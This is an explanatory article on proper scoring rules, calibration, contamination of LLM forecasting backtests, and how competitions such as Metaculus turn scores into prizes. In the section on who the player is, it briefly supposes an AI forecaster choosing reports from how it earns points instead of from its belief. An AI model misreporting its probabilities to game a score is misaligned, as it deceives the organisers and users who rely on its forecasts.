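# Proper scoring rules and point schemes for AI predictions on hidden test data

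## What is being scored, and why is the test data hidden?

A scoring rule is a formula that takes a stated probability and the actual outcome and returns a score. If a forecaster gives rain an 80% chance, the score is high if it rains and low if it doesn't. A scoring rule is called proper if a forecaster maximizes its expected score by stating the probability it believes. Weather services, forecasting sites and machine-learning competitions use proper rules to compare forecasters, and developers use them to train AI models.

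The idea comes from weather forecasting. Brier's *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950) described how a scoring scheme can lead forecasters into "playing the system", or choosing the forecast that will score well over the one they believe. Brier proposed a squared-error score to remove this incentive. Good's *Rational Decisions* (1952, reprinted 1992) suggested a method for encouraging people to make accurate probability estimates, and later authors trace the logarithmic score to that paper.

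### The game

Several AI systems receive the same list of yes/no questions. Each system submits a probability of "yes" for every question. The organiser closes submissions, reveals the outcomes, scores every report and credits points. One such cycle is a round, and a competition may have one round or many. The game has five quantities that are easy to run together:

- the belief, p, which is the probability the system holds;
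- the report, q, which is the probability it submits, and which may differ from p;
- the raw score, which the scoring rule computes from the report and the outcome;
- the points, which the organiser derives from the raw scores, for instance by subtracting the average score of the other players;
- the prize, which may be money, a rank or a job offer, and which depends on the points.

A system might be asked to report the probability q that a central bank will raise interest rates at its next meeting. The outcome x is 1 if the bank raises rates and 0 if it does not. The quadratic score, also known as the Brier score, is 1 − (q − x)², so a perfect report earns 1 and a completely wrong one earns 0. If the system believes the probability is 70% but reports 90%, it scores 0.99 if the bank raises rates and 0.19 if it does not. An honest report of 70% would score 0.91 or 0.51. Based on the system's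 70% belief, the expected score is 0.75 for the exaggerated report and 0.79 for the honest one.

That calculation determines what the system should report only if the system is trying to maximise its raw score. The *Scores FAQ* of Metaculus, a large forecasting site, describes several steps: each forecast receives a score, points compare the forecast with those of other people, and a forecaster's share of the prize pool depends on total points. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, observe that organisers rarely pay forecasters directly by their proper scores outside laboratory experiments. Most rank the forecasters and reward those at the top. Each step from score to prize can preserve or destroy the incentive to report honestly.

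### Two kinds of hidden data

The outcomes must be out of the players' sight when they report, and an organiser has two ways to arrange this.

One way to keep test data hidden is to withhold answers that already exist. Kaggle, a site that hosts machine-learning competitions, ranks models by how well they predict the labels, or correct answers, in an undisclosed test set. The organiser can grade all the predictions at once and use as many questions as it has labels. But because the answers already exist, they can leak through a copy on the web, a model's training text or, over many submissions, the scores themselves.

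The other way is to ask about events that have not happened yet. Researchers put unresolved questions to the system, wait for the answers, and then score its forecasts. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, call this the gold standard. It can take months or years, so researchers who want results sooner run a backtest, in which they ask the system to forecast from some past date and grade it on what has happened since. The answers in a backtest are already public, and a language model may have read them in training.

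*Reading or Remembering?* (2026) gives an example from economics. An analyst asks a model to read a 2021 statement by the US Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee and judge whether inflation is about to rise. A model trained on commentary from 2021 and 2022 can answer by recalling that inflation rose, without inferring anything from the statement.

No scoring rule can correct for a model having memorized the outcomes. A proper rule rewards honest probabilities, and a model that has memorized an outcome is nearly certain of it, so 100% is an honest report and gets full marks. That score gives no information about how the model would do on a question whose answer nobody knows.

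Partial memory of the outcome does nearly as much damage as full memory. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) models a contaminated report as a blend of the true outcome, with weight w, and the forecast the model would make without leakage. The squared gap between report and outcome is then (1 − w)² times what it would be without leakage. If the forecast without leakage is 60% and the event happens, the score is 0.84. With w = 0.5, the report becomes 80% and the score 0.96, a gain of 0.12, or 75% of the 0.16 that full memory would add. With w = 0.3, the gain is 51% of that amount. The blend is an assumption, and it leaves out leaked text that misleads the model, but it explains why even a small leak is enough to spoil a comparison.

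Zhang and Stadie prove that an organiser cannot measure contamination from scores alone, however many questions there are, because a good score on old questions may come from memory, skill or legitimate familiarity with the period. The usual check compares a model's scores before and after its training cutoff, the date at which its training text ends. They made an equivalent comparison on five leading models, using only questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's documented cutoff. Four of the five still did better on the older questions, by as much as 0.061 on the Brier scale relative to a crowd forecast. An auditor would read this pattern as leakage, but Zhang and Stadie attribute it to models knowing more about the weeks just after their cutoff than about later months.

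This reading depends on the documented cutoffs being right, and Paleka and colleagues give reasons for caution. An August 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o normally denied knowledge of anything after October 2023. When told that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date of a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi that month. They add that the model could have guessed, since the press had discussed a possible visit in October. Zhang and Stadie have a second piece of evidence for their reading, which is that the gaps collapsed together when they scored all five models over a common window of dates. To measure leakage, an auditor needs evidence beyond the scores, such as a reliable cutoff or a second model that cannot have had access to the answers.

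Some backtests reveal the answer even to a model with no memory of it. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have reached that age in 2026, so a system that has the grading date, 2025, can infer that the answer is no, because a yes could not have been confirmed by then. They found this kind of flaw in at least 3.8% of the questions in one widely used dataset. Search tools can also reveal answers, because web pages change without changing their stated date, and a search engine restricted to old pages still ranks them using current information.

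The safest rule for the game is to use events that are still undecided when the systems submit their predictions. If an organiser must use past events, those events should have happened after the model's release, since the weights of a released version normally stay fixed.

### One die, and a rule that rewards false reports

The most natural scoring rule gives a forecaster a score equal to the probability it assigned to what happened. A forecaster that reports an 80% chance of yes scores 0.8 if the answer is yes and 0.2 if it is no. Metaculus uses a single die to show why this rule fails. The question is whether the next roll will be a six. The forecaster knows the die is fair, so it believes the probability is 1/6, or about 17%.

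| Report for "six" | Paid if not a six | Paid if a six | Average over the six faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.80 |
| 17% (honest) | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.72 |
| 30% | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.63 |

The false report of 5% has a higher average score than the honest one, and 0% would do better still, with an average of 0.83. With belief p and report q, the expected score is pq + (1 − p)(1 − q), which equals (1 − p) + q(2p − 1), a straight line in q. If p is below one half, the line slopes down and the best report is 0%. If p is above one half, the line slopes up and the best report is 100%. If p is exactly one half, every report has the same expected score, so the forecaster has no incentive either to misreport or to be honest.

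In *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, Gneiting and Raftery (2005) call this the linear score and note that it is improper "despite its intuitive appeal". It is still commonly used, according to the review *Forecasting* (2020).

The quadratic score passes the same test. Its expected value is 1 − p(1 − p) − (p − q)². The report q affects only the last term, which penalizes its distance from the belief p and is zero only when q = p. For the die, the honest report has an expected score of 0.861, compared with 0.848 for a report of 5%, 0.843 for 30% and 0.833 for 0%.

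The general definitions follow the same pattern. Write S(q, x) for the score of report q when the outcome is x. A forecaster with belief p expects

p · S(q, 1) + (1 − p) · S(q, 0).

The rule is proper if, for every belief p, no report has a higher expected score than q = p. It is strictly proper if every other report has a lower expected score. People who rank systems by the share of questions they got right are using a rule that is proper but not strictly proper. It gives 1 point when the side the system called more likely comes true, and 0 otherwise. A system with a belief of 70% can expect 0.7 points from an honest report and the same from a report of 51% or 99%, so it has no reason to report 70% rather than any other number above 50%.

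In the game, a higher score is better, but the literature uses both conventions. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, report that most recent work treats the score as a penalty, so that lower is better.

### Calibration is not skill

A forecaster is calibrated if events it gives a 70% chance happen 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability it uses. Sharpness is how close its forecasts come to 0% or 100%. *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) points out that calibration depends on both the forecasts and the outcomes, while sharpness depends only on the forecasts. You can therefore measure sharpness before you know any outcomes.

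Calibration is easy to achieve. Suppose three systems forecast 1,000 questions, of which 300 will resolve yes. The first always reports the base rate of 30%, the share of questions that resolve yes. The second can tell likely cases from unlikely ones. The third reports only 0% or 100%.

| System | Reports | Questions that resolve yes | Calibrated? | Average quadratic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
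| Base rate | 30% on all 1,000 | 300 | Yes | 0.79 |
| Informed | 90% on 250 and 10% on 750 | 225 and 75 | Yes | 0.91 |
| All or nothing | 100% on 300 and 0% on 700 | 175 and 125 | No | 0.75 |

The base-rate system is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell one question from another. The all-or-nothing system is as sharp as possible and picks the right side three times in four, yet it scores lower than the base-rate system. Gneiting and colleagues describe the aim as maximising sharpness subject to calibration. In their simulation of 10,000 forecasts of a numerical quantity, a forecaster who issued the same long-run distribution every time passed a standard calibration check about as well as an ideal forecaster did.

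The first two systems in the table are equally well calibrated, but their Brier scores differ by 0.12, so a better Brier score does not necessarily mean better calibration. LessWrong's page on scoring rules treats it as a sign of better calibration, which is a common mistake.

Brier made the comparison with real weather. It rained three times in his ten sample forecasts. A forecaster who said 30% every time would have scored 0.42 on Brier's scale, where 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst possible, while the actual forecasts scored 0.19. On the game's higher-is-better scale, those scores are 0.79 and about 0.91. Brier did not dismiss the constant forecast, which is the right report for someone with no skill. It also beats forecasting a 0% chance of rain every day, which would have scored 0.70 on the game's scale.

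### Who is the player?

So far "the system" has held the beliefs, made the reports and wanted the score. With AI forecasters these roles can come apart.

The prize usually goes to people. Netflix offered $1,000,000 to the team whose algorithm best predicted film ratings, and Witkowski and colleagues note that recruiters use Kaggle to find the developers of the best models. The developer is the player in such a contest, and the developer's belief after seeing the model's output is the one that counts. Even if the model's output is an honest 70%, the developer may submit 90%.

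A model can also be the player if it uses information about how it will earn points to choose its reports. Experiments can test whether a given model does this.

The third candidate is the training process, which requires no intention on anyone's part. Training adjusts a model's parameters to improve its average score on past examples. Waghmare and Ziegel explain that a strictly proper rule makes this a sound way to estimate probabilities because, given enough data and a model flexible enough to express the truth, the best-scoring parameters reproduce the real frequencies. Maximum likelihood, the standard method of fitting statistical models, is the special case that uses the logarithmic score. In training, the actual frequency of "yes" among cases that look the same to the model replaces the belief p. In the die example, a model trained on many fair rolls with the linear score would therefore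 drift towards reporting 0% for a six.

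## Why does the logarithmic score reward honest probabilities?

The logarithmic score, or log score, is the natural logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what happened. A report of 80% earns ln 0.8 = −0.22 if the event happens and ln 0.2 = −1.61 if it does not. The best possible score is 0, which a forecaster earns by reporting 100% for something that happens.

### The proof

A forecaster with belief p that reports q expects a score of

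L(q) = p · ln q + (1 − p) · ln(1 − q).

To find the best report, differentiate with respect to q:

L′(q) = p/q − (1 − p)/(1 − q) = (p − q) / (q(1 − q)).

The denominator is positive for every q between 0 and 1, so the slope has the same sign as p − q. The expected score therefore rises while the report q is below the belief p and falls once q is above p. Its only maximum is at q = p, so the log score is strictly proper.

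The middle expression also shows why the log score, unlike the linear score, does not push reports to 0% or 100%. As q rises, an extra percentage point on "yes" gains less if the answer is "yes" (in proportion to 1/q) and loses more if it is "no" (in proportion to 1/(1 − q)). Weighted by the forecaster's belief, the gain and loss are equal at q = p.

Subtracting L(q) from L(p) gives the expected loss from a false report:

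L(p) − L(q) = p · ln(p/q) + (1 − p) · ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

This is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, information theory's standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. The numbers for a belief of 80% are below.

| Report | Score if yes | Score if no | Expected score | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
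| 70% | −0.357 | −1.204 | −0.526 | 0.026 |
| 80% (honest) | −0.223 | −1.609 | −0.500 | 0 |
| 90% | −0.105 | −2.303 | −0.545 | 0.044 |
| 99% | −0.010 | −4.605 | −0.929 | 0.429 |

Exaggerating by ten points lowers the expected score more here than understating by ten points does. The honest report still has the highest expected score, though LessWrong's page suggests that this asymmetry may tempt forecasters to err on the side of caution. If a system finds 70% and 90% equally plausible, its belief is 80%, and its best report is 80%. Understating helps only a system that cares about something besides the expected score, such as avoiding one very bad result.

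### Every proper rule comes from a convex curve

The log and quadratic scores belong to an infinite family of scoring rules that can all be constructed the same way. Let G(p) be the score that an honest forecaster with belief p expects. For the log score, G(0.5) is −0.693 and G(0.8) is −0.500. The second is higher because a more certain forecaster expects a better score.

For a fixed report q, the expected score p · S(q, 1) + (1 − p) · S(q, 0) is a straight line in the belief p. For example, under the quadratic score, the line for a report of 40% runs from 0.84 at p = 0 down to 0.64 at p = 1. Every possible report has its own line. If the rule is proper, the honest report is the best one at each belief, so G(p) is the height of the highest line at p. The upper edge of a set of straight lines can only bend upwards, so G is convex. The line for report q touches this curve at p = q and never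 rises above it, so it is a tangent.

The construction also works in reverse. Draw any convex curve over the interval from 0 to 1. When a forecaster reports q, draw the tangent at q, pay the height of the tangent at p = 1 if the answer is yes, and pay its height at p = 0 if the answer is no. In symbols,

S(q, 1) = G(q) + (1 − q) · G′(q) and S(q, 0) = G(q) − q · G′(q).

No tangent rises above the curve, so no other report has a higher expected score than the honest one. If the curve has no straight stretches, each tangent touches it at a single point and the rule is strictly proper. The vertical gap at p between the curve and the tangent for q is the expected score lost by reporting q instead of p. This gap is a Bregman divergence, and for the log score it is the Kullback-Leibler divergence above.

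McCarthy published a version of this result in 1956, and Savage another in 1971. As stated in *Linear Functions to the Extended Reals* (2021), Savage's theorem covers only rules with finite values, which excludes the log score. Gneiting and Raftery proved a general version that allows a score of minus infinity, but only if the forecaster gave the outcome a probability of zero.

Each of the three best-known scoring rules follows from a different curve. In the table, r is the reported probability of the outcome that occurred. The last two columns give the curvature G″, which measures how sharply the curve bends.

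| Rule | Score | G(p) | Curvature at 50% | Curvature at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | ln r | p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p) | 4 | 101 |
| Quadratic | 1 − (1 − r)² | 1 − p(1 − p) | 2 | 2 |
| Spherical | r / √(r² + (1 − r)²) | √(p² + (1 − p)²) | 2.8 | 1.0 |

For the log score, the slope of G at q is ln q − ln(1 − q). Substituting this into the formula for a "yes" gives q ln q + (1 − q) ln(1 − q) + (1 − q)(ln q − ln(1 − q)), which simplifies to ln q. For the quadratic score, the slope is 2q − 1, and the score for a "yes" is 2q − q², or 1 − (1 − q)². For the spherical score, the slope is (2q − 1)/R, where R = √(q² + (1 − q)²), and the score for a "yes" is q/R.

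The picture also explains two rules from the previous section. The share of questions a system gets right has the V-shaped curve G(p) = max(p, 1 − p). This curve is convex but straight on each side of 50%, so all reports on the same side tie. The linear score also has a convex curve, p² + (1 − p)², but its lines are not tangents. At a report of 80%, the curve has a slope of 1.2 and the line has a slope of 0.6. The line therefore crosses the curve and lies above it when the true probability is between 50% and 80%, where reporting 80% scores better on average than an honest report.

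An organiser who chooses a scoring rule also chooses which decisions the forecasts should serve, because the rule's curvature determines how much weight each decision gets. Gneiting and Raftery describe a theorem by Schervish (1989) under which a proper rule for yes/no questions is equivalent to a weighted collection of decisions, each with a probability threshold. For example, a farmer who covers the crops whenever the chance of frost exceeds 5% has a threshold of 5%. The quadratic score weights all thresholds equally, while the log score weights a threshold c by 1/(c(1 − c)), so a threshold of 1% counts about 25 times as much as one of 50%.

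### Splitting the score into calibration and resolution

An average score combines three things: how hard the questions were, how well the forecaster told them apart, and how well its percentages matched what happened. Meteorologists separate these by grouping the questions according to the reported probability. Suppose that a share f of the questions with report q resolve yes. The average quadratic score in that group is 1 − f(1 − f) − (q − f)². Averaging over the groups, and writing b for the base rate, gives

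average score = 1 − b(1 − b) + average of (f − b)² − average of (q − f)².

The first part, 1 − b(1 − b), is the score for always reporting the base rate. The average of (f − b)² is the resolution, which is high when the forecaster sorts questions into groups with very different outcomes. The average of (q − f)² is the miscalibration. Waghmare and Ziegel give the same split for proper rules in general, using the rule's own divergence instead of squared differences.

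The table below applies it to the three systems from the earlier example of 1,000 questions and to two new systems, which sort the questions as the informed system does but attach the wrong percentages.

| System | Resolution | Miscalibration | Quadratic score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate (30% throughout) | 0 | 0 | 0.790 | −0.611 |
| Informed (90% and 10%) | 0.120 | 0 | 0.910 | −0.325 |
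| Underconfident (80% and 20%) | 0.120 | 0.010 | 0.900 | −0.362 |
| Overconfident (99% and 1%) | 0.120 | 0.008 | 0.902 | −0.470 |
| All or nothing (100% and 0%) | 0.034 | 0.074 | 0.750 | −∞ |

The resolution and miscalibration columns use squared gaps, so they add up to the quadratic score. The underconfident and overconfident systems separate likely from unlikely outcomes as well as the informed one does. An organiser could correct both by relabelling their percentages, but this would not fix low resolution, where a system gives the same percentage to questions that need different ones.

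The quadratic score ranks the overconfident system above the underconfident one, and the log score reverses that order. More questions would not remove this disagreement, because propriety guarantees only that the true probabilities get the best expected score. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that proper rules can disagree about imperfect forecasters even with infinite data.

The split needs many forecasts in each group. If a perfectly calibrated system assigns a probability of 90% ten times, chance alone produces an average miscalibration of 0.9 × 0.1/10 = 0.009, which is more than the overconfident system's miscalibration in the table.

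### Where the log and quadratic scores differ

The log score is local, meaning that it depends only on the probability given to the outcome that occurred. This matters mainly when there are three or more outcomes, since on a yes/no question one probability fixes the other. Suppose one forecaster gives three teams 60%, 20% and 20%, another gives them 60%, 40% and 0%, and the first team wins. Both have a log score of −0.51. The quadratic score adds up the squared gaps between each probability and the result (1 for the winner, 0 for the others), which come to 0.24 for the first forecaster and 0.32 for the second.

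With three or more outcomes, the log score is the only smooth proper rule that depends only on the probability given to the outcome that occurred, apart from changes of scale and added constants. Call that probability r and the score s(r). Honesty is best only if a forecaster gains nothing on average by shifting a small amount of probability from one outcome to another, which requires r · s′(r) to have the same value for both outcomes. Because there are at least three outcomes, that value must be the same for every r, and only a multiple of ln r plus a constant satisfies this.

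Researchers disagree about whether locality is desirable. Gneiting and Raftery quote the statistician Bernardo, who held that a scientist's conclusions should be judged only by the probability they place close to the true value. Atmospheric scientists, however, have argued for rules that give credit for near misses.

If a forecaster reports 0% for something that happens, its log score is minus infinity, and so is any average that includes that question. The all-or-nothing system in the table received this score. The cause is how the convex function behind the log rule behaves at its endpoints. *Optimal Scoring Rule Design under Partial Knowledge* (2021) notes that this function is smooth only in the interior, while the functions behind the quadratic and spherical rules are smooth all the way to the endpoints.

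A few bad forecasts can dominate the total even if none of them is exactly 0%. *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (Greenberg, 2018) treats this as a practical defect. Greenberg was designing an app to teach people to make calibrated predictions, and worried that a player might never recover from one terrible forecast, or might give up. Comparisons between players would also depend on their one or two worst predictions, so it could take many more questions to find out who is better.

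Neyman's thesis, *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), makes the case for the log score's harsh penalty. The score suits an organiser that needs to distinguish very low probabilities from extremely low ones, because it gives forecasters a reason to think hard before ruling anything out.

Organisers can avoid infinite penalties by clipping reports, for instance by treating anything below 1% as 1% and anything above 99% as 99%. The worst log score is then −4.61. The rule is still proper, because a forecaster that believes 0.1% and reports it is scored as if it had said 1%, and no other report would give it a better expected score. The rule is no longer strictly proper, because every report between 0% and 1% earns the same score.

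Putting a floor under the score means the rule no longer always rewards honest probabilities, even though the floor resembles the previous remedy. Suppose the organiser accepts any report and raises every score below −4.61 to −4.61. A forecaster with a belief of 2% expects a score of −0.098 from an honest report. If it reports 0%, it gets the floor 2% of the time and a perfect 0 otherwise, for an expected score of −0.092. Under this floor, every forecaster with a belief between 0% and about 2.7% has a higher expected score if it reports 0%.

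Suppose an event has a true probability of 1%, and one system reports 1% while another reports 0.1%. The second system's expected loss is higher than the first's by 0.00008 under the quadratic score and 0.014 under the log score. These gaps can't be compared directly, because an organiser can multiply any score by a constant. A fairer comparison is the number of independent questions needed for the gap to reach twice its standard error, the typical size of a chance difference. That number is about 1,960 under the quadratic score and 1,070 under the log score. The log score therefore separates the systems with fewer questions, but both scores need many when events are this rare.

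### Forecasts of quantities

Some questions ask for a number, such as tomorrow's temperature, and the forecaster reports a whole distribution. The log score extends directly to this case by taking the logarithm of the density, the height of the forecaster's probability curve at the true value. It is strictly proper, but Gneiting and Raftery report that in the 2005 Evaluating Predictive Uncertainty Challenge, where some quantities could take only certain values, it encouraged entrants to place artificially high densities on those values. A spike that holds 10% of the probability within a width of one millionth has a density of 100,000 and scores 11.5 if the true value falls inside it. Narrowing the spike further raises that score without limit. The problem disappears if the organiser asks for probabilities of the possible values instead of densities.

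The main alternative is the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS. For each threshold y, the forecaster's distribution implies a probability F(y) that the quantity will be at or below y. The CRPS gives each of these yes/no forecasts a squared error and adds the errors up over all thresholds. With higher scores better,

CRPS = −∫ (F(y) − 1{y ≥ x})² dy,

where x is the true value and 1{y ≥ x} is 1 if y is at least x and 0 otherwise. The CRPS is strictly proper for distributions with a finite mean. If the forecaster names a single number, it reduces to the absolute error with a minus sign.

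Unlike the log score, the CRPS takes into account how far the predicted values are from the outcome. Suppose a football team scores two goals. One forecaster gave 40% to two goals and 30% each to one and three. Another gave 40% to two goals and 30% each to zero and seven. Both have a log score of −0.92, but their CRPS values are −0.18 and −0.63.

The CRPS also penalises large misses less heavily. Suppose a bell-shaped temperature forecast is centred on 20°C with a standard deviation of 2°C. If the true temperature is 26°C, the log density score is −6.1 and the CRPS is −4.9. At 32°C, the scores are −19.6 and −10.9. The log penalty grows with the square of the distance, while the CRPS penalty grows roughly in proportion to the distance. Waghmare and Ziegel call the CRPS the most popular rule in meteorology for real-valued quantities.

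### Small misreports cost little

The expected score is highest at the honest report and changes little near it. For a report q close to the belief p, the expected loss is about half the curvature at the peak times the squared misreport, which gives (q − p)²/(2p(1 − p)) for the log score and exactly (q − p)² for the quadratic score. At a belief of 80%, a misreport of one percentage point lowers the expected score by about 0.0003 under the log score and 0.0001 under the quadratic score.

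Expected score is nearly flat around the honest report, so rounding does almost no harm. A forecaster that rounds to the nearest 5% loses at most 0.0007 in expected score under the quadratic rule. But the flatness also means that a proper rule gives little protection against outside incentives. Suppose an organiser pays $100 times the quadratic score, and somebody else pays the forecaster $1 for every ten percentage points it adds to its report. The forecaster profits most by adding five points, which earns $0.50 from the outside payer and costs $0.25 in expected payment from the organiser. If the organiser pays ten times as much, the most profitable misreport shrinks to half a point, but no finite payment eliminates it.

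### Paying a forecaster to do research

Flatness also affects a forecaster's incentive to put in effort. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* shows that the divergence measuring the expected loss from a false report also measures the value of new information. If research moves a forecaster's belief from q to p, its expected score rises by exactly the amount it would have lost by reporting q while believing p.

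Suppose a system assigns an event a probability of 50% and could run a search that would change this to 60% or 40%, with equal chances. Its expected quadratic score is 0.75 without the search and 0.76 with it. At $100 per unit of score, the search adds $1 to the system's expected payment. If the search costs $5, the system skips it and reports an honest 50%. The organiser would have to pay more than $500 per unit to make the search worthwhile.

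An organiser with a limited budget can choose a different rule. *Binary Scoring Rules that Incentivize Precision* (Neyman, Noarov and Weinberg, 2020) studies this choice using a coin whose chance of heads is unknown and equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. A forecaster must state the probability that tomorrow's flip lands heads, and today it may flip the coin as often as it likes at a fixed cost per flip. Every proper rule gives it an incentive to report its final belief honestly, but the rules differ in how many flips they make worthwhile.

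Neyman and colleagues derived an index for each rule in a broad class. Of two rules, the one with the lower index leads to a smaller expected error once flips are cheap enough. Their simulations suggest that the index also predicts well at ordinary costs. The best rule depends on how the organiser measures error. For the average absolute or squared error, the rule −√((1 − r)/r), which penalises confident mistakes even more harshly than the log score, is very close to optimal. The log score is nearly optimal for the fourth power of the error, the quadratic score for the sixteenth and the spherical score for the 128th.

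Curvature helps to explain this order. After n flips, one more flip raises the expected score by roughly G″(p) · p(1 − p)/(2n²), and the forecaster stops when this gain falls below the cost of a flip. For the log score, G″(p) · p(1 − p) equals 1, so the forecaster flips every coin about equally often. Under the quadratic score, the forecaster flips a coin with a 1% chance of heads about a fifth as often as a fair coin. When the error is raised to a high power, the largest misses count most. These tend to come from coins near 50%, so rules that direct more flips to those coins do better.

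The answer changes again if the forecaster's only decision is whether to do the research. Li, Hartline, Shan and Wu find in *Optimization of Scoring Rules* (2020) that the best rule with a bounded score in that case has a V-shaped curve, and that standard rules such as the quadratic can be very far from optimal. In the search example, the V-shaped rule is the share of correct answers. The system's expected score is 0.5 without the search and 0.6 with it. The search therefore adds 0.1, compared with 0.01 under the quadratic rule, although both scores range from 0 to 1.

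The V-shaped rule, which encourages the most effort, therefore gives the system no reason to report 60% rather than 90%. Mixing in a strictly proper rule fixes this, because the sum of a proper rule and a strictly proper one is strictly proper. With nine parts of the V-shaped rule to one part of the quadratic, the search is still worth 0.091, and only the honest report maximizes the expected score. The penalty for a false report is then a tenth of the penalty under the quadratic score alone.

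A competition with many questions adds a further difficulty, since a forecaster can work hard on some and neglect others. Li and colleagues warn that averaging the scores of separate tasks, as most competitions do, can also be very far from optimal. Hartline, Shan and colleagues (2022), in *Optimal Scoring Rules for Multi-dimensional Effort*, propose two simple alternatives. One adds up the scores for the separate tasks and keeps the total within the range the organiser can pay. The other pays the maximum if the reports pass a threshold and nothing otherwise. They prove that the better of the two is always within a constant factor of the best possible rule, even when the forecaster decides how much effort to make as it goes along.

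## How do competitions turn scores into points and prizes?

A competition can rescale raw scores and compare players without changing which prediction is best for a player to report, but dividing the prize money can change that prediction.

### Two changes that are always safe

An organiser can multiply a proper score by a positive number fixed in advance, and can add any amount that the player's report does not affect. Call the multiplier a and the added amount c, so that a report of q earns a · S(q, x) + c points. A player with belief p then expects

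a · [p · S(q, 1) + (1 − p) · S(q, 0)] + the expected value of c.

The last term is the same for every q, so the new rule multiplies the honest report's lead over any other report by a. Because a is positive, a proper rule stays proper and a strictly proper rule stays strictly proper.

The amount c may depend on the question, the rivals' reports and even the outcome. The proof fails only if the player's report can change c, for instance if rivals see the report and react to it.

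The multiplier must not depend on the outcome, because otherwise players can do better by reporting something other than their belief. If the organiser multiplies the score by a₁ when the answer is yes and by a₀ when it is no, a player who believes the probability of yes is p does best to report a₁p / (a₁p + a₀(1 − p)). For example, if a yes doubles the score and a no leaves it unchanged, a player with a belief of 50% does best to report 67%.

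### Baseline and Peer scores

Metaculus starts from the log score, whose negative values users found unintuitive. Its Baseline score rescales the log score so that a prediction of 50% earns 0 and a perfect prediction earns 100. On a yes/no question, the Baseline score is 100 × (1 + log₂ r), where r is the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. Metaculus accepts only predictions between 0.1% and 99.9%, so the lowest possible Baseline score is −897.

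The Peer score compares players with each other. It is 100 times the average difference between a player's log score and the log scores of everyone else on the question. Suppose three AI systems, A, B and C, answer the same question.

| Player | Report | Baseline if yes | Baseline if no | Peer if yes | Peer if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | +67.8 | −132.2 | +63.4 | −97.3 |
| B | 60% | +26.3 | −32.2 | +20.3 | +6.7 |
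| C | 30% | −73.7 | +48.5 | −83.7 | +90.6 |

The Peer scores add up to zero whichever way the question resolves, since A's lead over B is also B's deficit to A.

Both scores are safe changes to the log score. The Baseline score multiplies it by a constant and adds 100, and the Peer score multiplies it by 100 and subtracts an amount that only the rivals control. If A's belief is 80%, its expected Peer score is 31.3 with an honest report and 26.8 with a report of 90%. The gap of 4.4 points is 100 times the 0.044 that A would lose from the same exaggeration under the plain log score. Different rivals would change both expected scores by the same amount.

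### Why a squared prize can reward exaggeration

In a Metaculus tournament, a player's rank depends on the sum of its Peer scores. Its share of the prize pool is proportional to the square of that sum, and a player with a negative sum gets nothing. Squaring the sum can make the scoring improper, and Metaculus calls the method only "essentially proper", provided the tournament has enough independent questions.

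For example, suppose a player believes the answer to the last question of a tournament is yes with 80% probability. Reporting 80% scores +68 if the answer is yes and −132 if it is no, while reporting 90% scores +85 or −232. The example uses Baseline points to keep the arithmetic simple. It also treats the other players' totals as fixed, so the prize rises in proportion to the square of the player's own total.

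| Points before the last question | Expected square, reporting 80% | Expected square, reporting 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,063,184 | 1,059,745 |
| 100 | 22,579 | 27,380 |

A player with 1,000 points does better by reporting honestly, while one with 100 points does better by exaggerating. The expected square of a total equals the square of its expected value plus its variance, so the rule rewards risk as well as accuracy. Reporting 90% lowers the average score by 6.4 points and raises the variance from 6,400 to about 16,100. At 1,000 points, the lower average reduces the expected square by more than the added variance raises it. At 100 points, a wrong answer leaves the total below zero under either report and wins nothing, so only the prize for a right answer matters. Reporting 99% would be even better for this player, with an expected square of 31,681.

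Even the player with 1,000 points has some reason to exaggerate, though 90% goes too far. As long as both possible totals are positive, the best report satisfies

q/(1 − q) = p/(1 − p) × (total if yes)/(total if no).

The totals act as a multiplier that depends on the outcome. With 1,000 points, the best report is about 84%, but it improves the expected square by only 0.1%. With 5,000 points, the best report is 80.7%.

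Peer scores change the direction of the distortion. Suppose a player believes the probability of yes is 80%. If the player and all its rivals report 80%, its Peer score is zero whether the answer is yes or no, and the formula gives 80% as its best report. If the rivals report 90%, the player gains points when the answer is no, and with 1,000 points its best report is about 78.6%. The squared prize thus pushes reports away from the crowd, which may mean towards 50%.

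Earlier in a tournament, the points a player expects from later questions have the same effect as points already earned. A strong player's expected total grows in proportion to the number of questions, so its incentive to misreport shrinks quickly as the tournament gets longer. An average player expects a total near zero, and even when it is lucky, its total typically grows only with the square root of the number of questions. An average player therefore needs a much longer tournament before honest reporting is nearly optimal.

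The squared rule encourages a player to take risks until its share of the pool reaches 25%, and discourages risk after that. With the rivals' totals fixed, the player's share rises faster and faster with its total up to that point and more slowly beyond it. Few players reach 25%. Sylvain's *New Tournament Scoring* applied the rule to past Metaculus tournaments and found that the best forecaster would have received 21% of the pool on average and the top ten 73%.

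Metaculus accepted the squared rule's flaws because the alternatives also had flaws. Prizes proportional to total scores gave everyone a small amount. The rule in use at the time, based on the exponential of the total score, gave 41% of the prizes to the best forecaster, which Sylvain judged too concentrated. Squaring also moderately penalizes joining late. A player who joins halfway gets a quarter of the prize they would have won by earning the same Peer score per question from the start.

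Sylvain also tested what happens when an organiser adds five questions as easy as whether the sun will rise tomorrow. Each question gives every player about 100 Baseline points and no Peer points. A player's Baseline total would rise from 1,200 to 1,700, which doubles its square, while a Peer total of 600 would stay the same. Of the methods Sylvain compared, only the square of the Peer total passed this test.

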